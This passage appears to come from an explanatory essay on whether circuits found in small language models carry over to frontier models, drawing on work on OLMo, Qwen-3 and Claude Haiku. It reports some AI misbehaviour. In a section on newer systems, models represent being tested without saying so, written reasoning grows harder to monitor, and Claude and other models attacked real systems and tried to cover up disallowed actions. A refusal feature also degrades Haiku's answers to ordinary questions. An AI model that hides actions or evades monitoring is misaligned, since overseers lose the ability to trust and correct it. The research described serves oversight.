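The ranking describes the result of training. Huang and colleagues also explain how a small network loses the rare task during training, through what they call gradient interference. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the parameters in a direction, computed from the gradient, that would have lowered the loss on that batch. A batch with rare examples moves them towards the rare task. The batches that follow contain only common examples. A small network still has a lot to learn from these, so they produce large updates that overwrite the change. A large network has already learned nearly everything useful about the common tasks, so the same batches produce small updates, and what it learned about the rare task survives until the next rare example.

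The simplest case is a network with one neuron, which can point towards the common task, towards the rare task or somewhere in between. Let *θ* be the angle by which it has turned towards the rare task. If the angle starts at a small value *θ*<sub>0</sub>, then after *G* batches of common examples it is roughly

$$\theta_G \approx (1 - 2\eta)^G \, \theta_0$$

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each nudge. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 82% of the turn is left after 10 batches but only 13% after 100. With a second neuron, each task can have its own.

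If this account is right, the spacing of rare examples should matter as well as their number. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplying all the missed examples in one batch, so that the overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little of the task from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept most of what they had learned and added to it.

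*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for models trained further on new material. Training a model on text it had generated itself nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models already close to capacity, which couldn't learn anything new without overwriting something old.

### Rare tasks in real language models

Because a linear network is very different from a transformer, Huang and colleagues also trained five language models with the OLMo design. The models are named 4M to 4B but have 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained them all on the same ordinary text, up to 210 billion tokens, and mixed in an invented task at a controlled rate.

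In these tasks, 100 randomly chosen tokens each stood for a number from 0 to 99. Each example in the comparison task had two of these tokens, followed by a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" meant true. In the other task, the third token stood for the sum modulo 100. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs appeared in training and the rest were used for testing, so a model couldn't pass by memorising pairs. Task examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

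The larger models could learn tasks that appeared less often in the training data than the smaller models needed. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often went beyond memorising the training pairs. They also represented the numbers on more circles of the kind that Nanda and colleagues found in their one-layer network. So a circuit that forms readily in a toy model trained only on modular addition can fail to form in a much bigger model that is also learning other things.

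The evidence that interference causes this is less direct. In the 20M model, updates from ordinary text often lined up with the direction that would improve the comparison task. The average similarity was 0.10, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and it varied widely between batches. In the 1B model, the similarity was close to zero. But a positive average would mean that ordinary text slightly helped the small model with the task, so the case for interference depends on the variation between batches. The measurement also covered only selected neurons in the first layer.

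Another possible explanation is poor tuning. Huang and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are much more sensitive to training settings than larger ones. When they picked settings at random, 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Some of the apparent effect of size in the smallest OLMo models may therefore be due to a badly chosen setting.

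Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a separate study found the same pattern with different material. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a 70-million-parameter model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Above 30%, its accuracy began to climb. Larger models began memorising the biographies at lower shares. Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who leaves out an item entirely if others are worth more for the space they take up. They warn that a small model's performance on a narrow subject may be almost no guide to how a larger one will do.

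### What more data can fix

A small model that fails at a task may just need more training. To separate that from a real limit of size, Huang and colleagues use a standard formula for the loss of a model with *M* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

$$L(M, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{M^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A* and *B* are constants. More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. If a small model would still fall short of a large one even with unlimited data, closing part of the gap requires a larger model; otherwise, more data is enough.

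The formula gives a rough idea of where the line falls. Huang and colleagues take *α* as 0.46 and *β* as 0.51. If the large model divides its computing budget ideally between parameters and data, its last term is *α*/*β*, or about 0.9, times its middle term. A small model with unlimited data has no last term, so it can match the large one as long as its middle term is no more than 1.9 times as big. That allows it to be smaller by a factor of

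$$1.9^{1/0.46} \approx 4$$

The formula implies that more data alone could let a model a quarter of the size catch up, but not one a tenth of the size. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained on unlimited data, and the formula may break down there. It also concerns average loss, which doesn't show which abilities the smaller model lacks.

The OLMo runs suggest that the tasks smaller models fail to learn are those that appear rarely in the training data. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes improved at it in step with their general language ability, and the larger ones reached the same performance sooner. When it appeared once per batch, the smaller models levelled off one after another while the larger ones kept improving.

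### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities that come with size appear abruptly at some scale. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and gave examples in which performance stayed near chance and then rose sharply. It also cautioned that better data or training might bring the same ability to smaller models.

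Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of these jumps are a "mirage" produced by the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, a model gets each one right with probability *q*, and it scores only if all ten are right. Its chance of scoring is *q*<sup>10</sup>. As *q* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The first gain is easy to miss and the second looks like a breakthrough, although *q* rose by 20 percentage points each time.

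This explains some jumps but not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the mirage paper's captions, which say that the abilities in its graphs "evaporate". *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that some abilities appear only once a model's pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when performance is scored continuously. It also found that models with the same data, design and pretraining loss do equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. The OLMo results suggest an exception, because at the same general loss the larger models were better at the rarest tasks.

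Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, take a position between the two camps. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, depending on whether they had learned the general method. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. But most researchers train only one model per size, so their graphs jump wherever a failed run is followed by a successful one at the next size. With width fixed, the first successes came at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs succeeded. The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

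Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the Pythia models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. On a sequence-repetition test, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Within a single training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next.

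Probability can hide progress even though it is a continuous score. If the loss on a token falls from 10 to 5, its probability only rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, which looks flat on a graph. The patching results are more convincing. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the leap and inserted them into the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had much of what it needed apart from the right attention patterns.

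Many apparent jumps in ability look gradual under better scoring methods, but individual models do acquire some mechanisms abruptly, and the training time and model size at which this happens depend partly on chance. Predicting a particular ability from smaller models is still unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases reviewed.

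Transfer depends less on whether performance improves smoothly with model size than on whether the underlying mechanism changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a capability mechanistically emergent only if the large model's mechanism is qualitatively different from the small one's. Smooth improvement doesn't rule out such a difference. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends comparing continuous scores and internal measurements across both model sizes and random seeds.

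### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) made internal measurements of this kind in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" comes after it, so the model has to select the noun before it writes the article.

The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", the more common article. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes chose "an", and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in over 80% of the cases that called for it. In that model, features for the planned word were active before the article and promoted "an". Switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fivefold corrected many of its errors. Amplification also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often had too few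 planning features active when they failed, while the smallest models rarely had any active.

On a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". They had the information but didn't use it to choose the verb. Anyone who studied only the 0.6-billion-parameter model would have found a simple preference for the common word and might have concluded that Qwen-3 doesn't plan. Even this small model is larger than nearly all models trained on simplified text.

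### Why absence is weak evidence

A small model can lack a circuit because the task was too rare in its training text, other tasks used up its capacity, the random seed was unlucky or the training settings were poor. Each of these reasons applies less strongly to a large model, so failing to find a circuit in a small model is weak evidence that a large one lacks it.

Finding a circuit in a small model is better evidence about larger models than failing to find one. In Huang and colleagues' linear network, the top four features always include the top three, so a wider network learns everything a narrower one does, and more. Real transformers follow this pattern less strictly, since a larger one may use a better method in place of a smaller one's shortcut. But if a small model learns a mechanism from ordinary text, a larger model probably has the capacity for it too.

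The earlier made-up example, in which a failed search lowered the probability from 30% to 13%, assumed that a small model would show the circuit 80% of the time if the large one had it. For a rare task, 10% might be more realistic. If small models also show the circuit 2% of the time when the large one lacks it, finding it raises the probability that the large model has it from 30% to 68%, while not finding it lowers that probability only to 28%. This asymmetry depends on the 2% figure. If the simplified text produces the circuit as an artefact in 10% of small models, finding it is no evidence. For something as common as copying, on the other hand, a well-trained small model without the circuit would be surprising.

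A mechanism's absence from a small model is more informative if researchers train several seeds and tune each model size properly. They can also make the task more frequent in the training text. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be a more efficient way to teach a task than using a larger model, and it would help distinguish what a small model can't represent from what it merely didn't learn. But the resulting circuit comes from altered text, which makes the text premise harder to defend.

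It is also unclear how far the ranking extends, because the largest OLMo model has 4.7 billion parameters, the injected tasks were artificial, and Huang and colleagues varied complexity only in the linear network. They present competition as one explanation alongside others, such as large models learning more from each example.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can also shift performance substantially without any change in pretraining compute. Post-training changes the frequencies used in the ranking. A task that made up one token in a million during pretraining might make up a tenth of post-training, and its features would then outrank many that had previously kept them out of the model. A frontier system may therefore have mechanisms that we would not expect from its size or pretraining text, and studying a small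 model that has only been pretrained would not help us predict them.

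## What has been found inside frontier models

Size and post-training can both add mechanisms that small models lack, so some of the evidence has to come from frontier systems themselves. Most of the published work comes from Anthropic, which can examine the weights of its own Claude models. The most detailed studies concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that was close to the frontier when it came out in October 2024.

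Researchers first used some of the methods in these studies on tiny models. Often only the method has carried over to larger models, but this can be mistaken for confirmation that the small-model findings hold there too.

### The same method at both ends of the scale

Sparse autoencoders are the clearest example. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers trained them on a one-layer language model, and in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. An autoencoder turns a vector *x* from the model into feature activations *f* and then rebuilds the vector from them:

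$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training looks for the weights that make the following as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features. Suppose that *λ* is 1 and that two features, each with an activation of 2, would rebuild a vector exactly. The loss is then 4. If a single feature with an activation of 3 leaves a squared error of 0.5, the loss is 3.5, so training leads to the single feature despite its error. An autoencoder therefore nearly always leaves part of the model's activity unexplained.

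One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model mention the bridge constantly. So the method found a feature that affects what a large model writes. It didn't show which circuits produce or use the feature, or that any circuit in the one-layer model also exists in Claude.

Autoencoders can also find readable features where there is no learned mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists autoencoders among several methods that give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. This probably happens because even a random network maps similar text to similar vectors, and the autoencoder picks up the patterns in the text. Running the same method on an untrained copy of the model is a useful control.

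Anthropic's researchers used autoencoders partly because the individual neurons in their one-layer model were hard to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that this finding doesn't hold for modern models. The paper estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

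Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, also withdraws one of its examples, the car feature that an image network seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons.

If this is right, researchers generalised a negative result from a tiny model too far. But the tools and standards have changed along with the models, so the 0 and the 90% aren't directly comparable. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations. The choice of text also matters, and the blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants the same tests run on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

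### Models built to be readable

OpenAI's researchers changed the model instead of the tool by training transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the smallest circuits they could find in a sparse model were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with about the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance, so the sparse model depended on these parts.

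This is good evidence for the identification premise, but it comes from a kind of model that nobody deploys. To link sparse models to dense ones, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, together with "bridges", linear maps that translate vectors between the two models at each layer. Text can then pass through some layers of the dense model, cross a bridge and continue through the sparse one. Training requires every such mixed route to predict text well.

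That is a stricter test than a similarity score, because a sparse layer has to produce useful results from a dense layer's output. But two layers can turn the same input into the same output by different steps, and each dense model needs a new sparse model to pair with it. The problem of keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remained unsolved.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on SimpleStories, and Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an understandable role, far more than in the dense ones. The two SimpleStories models learned from the same corpus, so the simple text can't by itself explain the difference.

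### Attribution graphs

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic used a method that works on an existing model, one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe it in roughly these steps:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Like an autoencoder it has many features, few of them active at once, but it predicts what the MLPs will write to the residual stream. A feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.
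2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the prompt in question, copy the original model's attention patterns and add an error term wherever the transcoder is wrong, so that the output matches exactly.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, and remove the connections that hardly matter.

Within this setup, the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is its activation *a<sub>s</sub>* times a fixed weight *w<sub>st</sub>*, and the input to *t* is the sum of its contributions:

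$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{st}$$

In an example with made-up numbers, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin". If a "say a capital" feature contributes 0.9 and an error term contributes 0.4, the total is 2.5, and 16% of it comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

Replacement models leave much of the original model's behaviour unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues tested one without error terms on tokens that the original, a small 18-layer model, predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original's half the time. With their usual settings, removing minor connections makes a graph ten times smaller but loses another 20% of the behaviour it explains, and the graph can still have hundreds of nodes.

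Copying the attention patterns is the more serious limitation for judging transfer. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why attention went there. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" seems to have hardly any influence, perhaps because it acts by directing attention. The matching step of an induction head and the choice of "keys" over "cabinet" in the agreement circuit also work by directing attention. In large models, this method is therefore worst at checking the steps that researchers understand best in small ones.

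The replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model, so Anthropic's researchers test their graphs by suppressing or amplifying features in the original. Their method guarantees some agreement with the graphs, so changes in the original model's output are the most informative results.

### Mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present these successes as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

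One of the simpler successes is an account of how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also uses a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside these two steps. Earlier work had found similar reasoning in other language models, but studying a model trained only on children's stories could hardly have predicted this result, because such stories mention few state capitals.

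The researchers also found that Haiku sometimes plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the first word of the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the likely last word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

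Studying small models would have misled researchers here. Similarly, the smallest Qwen-3 models showed almost no sign of the planning that larger ones use to choose between "a" and "an".

Model size also affects how much different languages share features. Willison (2025) notes in *27th March 2025* that Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in smaller models. The smaller models did share some features, so researchers could have predicted from them that sharing exists, but not how common it becomes. A model trained only on English stories can't be used to study this sharing, but one trained on both the English and Japanese versions of SimpleStories could, and it would take little compute to train.

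Research on small models came closest to correctly predicting a frontier model's mechanism in the case of position counting. When text has a fixed line width, a model has to work out when to start a new line, although it sees tokens and not characters. In a study published in October 2025, Anthropic's researchers found that Haiku represents both the number of characters in the current line and the line width as positions along curves in a few dimensions. Attention heads then rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the two line up when the line is nearly full.

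The toy models of modular addition might have led someone to predict that a frontier model would represent character counts on a curve and compare them by rotation. That would have been the right type of solution, but with the wrong shape of curve. The toy curves are closed circles because modular addition wraps around, while a character count has a beginning and an end. Much the same is true of Haiku's addition, which uses separate routes for the rough size and the last digit of the sum.

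None of these predictions comes from a model trained on simplified text. The partial successes come from toy models, and researchers could recognise each resemblance only after seeing the large model.

### Do circuits survive post-training?

Most small models have only been pretrained, so the role premise depends partly on whether circuits keep doing the same job after post-training. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a relevant preliminary experiment on Haiku in *Circuits Updates*. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

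The cause was in the attention. Normally, certain heads look from the end of the prompt to the correct option. If the harmful sentence adds a refusal component *r* to a head's query *q* and a harm component *h* to an option's key *k*, the head's score for that option becomes

$$(q + r)^{\top} W (k + h) = q^{\top} W k + q^{\top} W h + r^{\top} W k + r^{\top} W h$$

The researchers found that refusal and harm features interact to lower the correct answer's score, which corresponds to a negative last term. Suppose the correct option normally scores 5 and the other scores 0, so the correct option gets 99% of the attention. If the last term is −5 and the two middle terms are zero, both options score 0 and each gets half the attention. Suppressing one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

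The circuit for choosing an answer therefore seems to be intact, but a refusal feature can divert it. Someone who had studied the same circuit in a pretrained model would have described its parts correctly and still mispredicted the model's answers to these prompts. An accuracy near 50% also fits a model that loses track of the answer better than one that deliberately picks the wrong one, which should score close to zero. (It could also be a mixture of questions that the model always gets right and questions that it always gets wrong.)

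This evidence about post-training is indirect because Goel and colleagues didn't compare Haiku with a copy that had only been pretrained. *Seven Mental* adds that Haiku's general feature for harmful requests combines more specific ones learned in pretraining. If so, post-training builds on existing features rather than replacing them, at least in this case. A direct test would patch the same circuit in the pretrained and post-trained versions of one model.

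### What newer systems add

A current frontier system differs from a small story model in more than size. It is also trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks, so a circuit may form because it increases reward, even if it doesn't help predict text. The system may write pages of reasoning before it answers. It can put an intermediate result in that text and read it later, so part of the mechanism lies outside any single pass through the layers. When it uses tools such as a calculator or a search engine, part of the work happens outside the model.

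Long contexts could break a circuit that works well on short stories. The simplified induction head described earlier gave the right token a score of 5 and three others a score of 0, so the right token got 98% of the attention. With 100,000 other tokens in the context, the same score would give it

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + 100{,}000} \approx 0.15\%$$

The score would have to rise to about 15.4 to get back to 98%. A frontier system could still use the same match-and-copy algorithm, but it would need much sharper attention or some way to narrow the search.

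Many large models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many separate MLPs and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A small model with a single MLP per layer has no equivalent of the router. The difference may not matter much at the level of neurons. Cammarata found the two designs about equally readable, and testingthewaters summarises a related Goodfire study in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised the loss by only 2.9%. It is unknown whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished designs.

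In models newer than Haiku 3.5, researchers have mostly read out what a model represents and have traced fewer circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to put activations into words. One of the pair, *V*, describes a vector *h* in ordinary language, and the other, *R*, tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training reduces

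$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The descriptions became more informative during training for all three models tested (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). In an audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training requires a description to be useful for rebuilding the vector but not to be faithful, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

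Another of Anthropic's methods, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in an intermediate layer affect later layers. It averages these estimates over many positions to produce one linear map per layer, which turns a vector into a list of concepts. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, the lens revealed a small "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words and that its multi-step reasoning depends on. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. They also released a demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

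These results go beyond showing that a method runs on a large model. If the Texas step in the Dallas example is typical, the model would generally hold such intermediate results in the workspace. But reading out a concept from the workspace, or from any shared representation, doesn't show how the model computes or uses it.

### Two views of where to work

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main long-term goal of breaking models down into understandable parts and working out how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of detail.

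Problems in current models have prompted this work. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing at the time. Lindsey doesn't consider the new tools reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

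Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe turning from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where they could measure progress. In a talk about it, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds to being evaluated. A story model with a few million parameters shows no comparable behaviour, because it has no representation of being tested.

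Many researchers still start with small models and work up to larger ones. A directory entry titled *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse engineering networks, among them Bushnaq, whose group developed adversarial parameter decomposition. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* argues that researchers can develop ways of reading weights on sparse models now, and apply them to ordinary models once someone finds the right units to divide those models into.

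Small models can also help explain observations in large ones. Anthropic's researchers had noticed that many of the connections they calculated between features in Haiku went unused over millions of tokens. They suspected interference, meaning accidental connections that arise because many features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, but they had no further evidence. Turner, Wu and Batson, also at Anthropic, therefore trained a one-layer transformer and scored its connections by how strongly they affect the output and whether the effect helps (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026).

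The two camps disagree less about transfer than it might seem. These arguments for small models concern tools and explanations that might carry over, and neither study claims that a circuit from a one-layer model or a story model also operates in Claude. Lindsey's reasons concern how urgent and tractable different kinds of work are, so the announcement isn't evidence that small-model circuits fail to transfer.

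### Who can check

Every circuit described here in a commercial model was reported by the company that built the model. Anthropic has published code for attribution graphs and released natural language autoencoders for open models, so outsiders can test whether these methods work on a model such as Qwen. But they can't check whether Haiku plans its rhymes, or examine the three-quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight.

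Outsiders also can't test the text premise for Claude. They don't have its training text, so they can't count the rhyming couplets or fixed-width documents in it, and they can't compare the model before and after post-training. Very large open models such as Kimi K3 are a partial substitute, but researchers would still have to extrapolate any mechanism they found there to Claude or GPT.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. A deal might let Goodfire's researchers test their claims about readable neurons on OpenAI's own models, but they would then no longer be independent of OpenAI.
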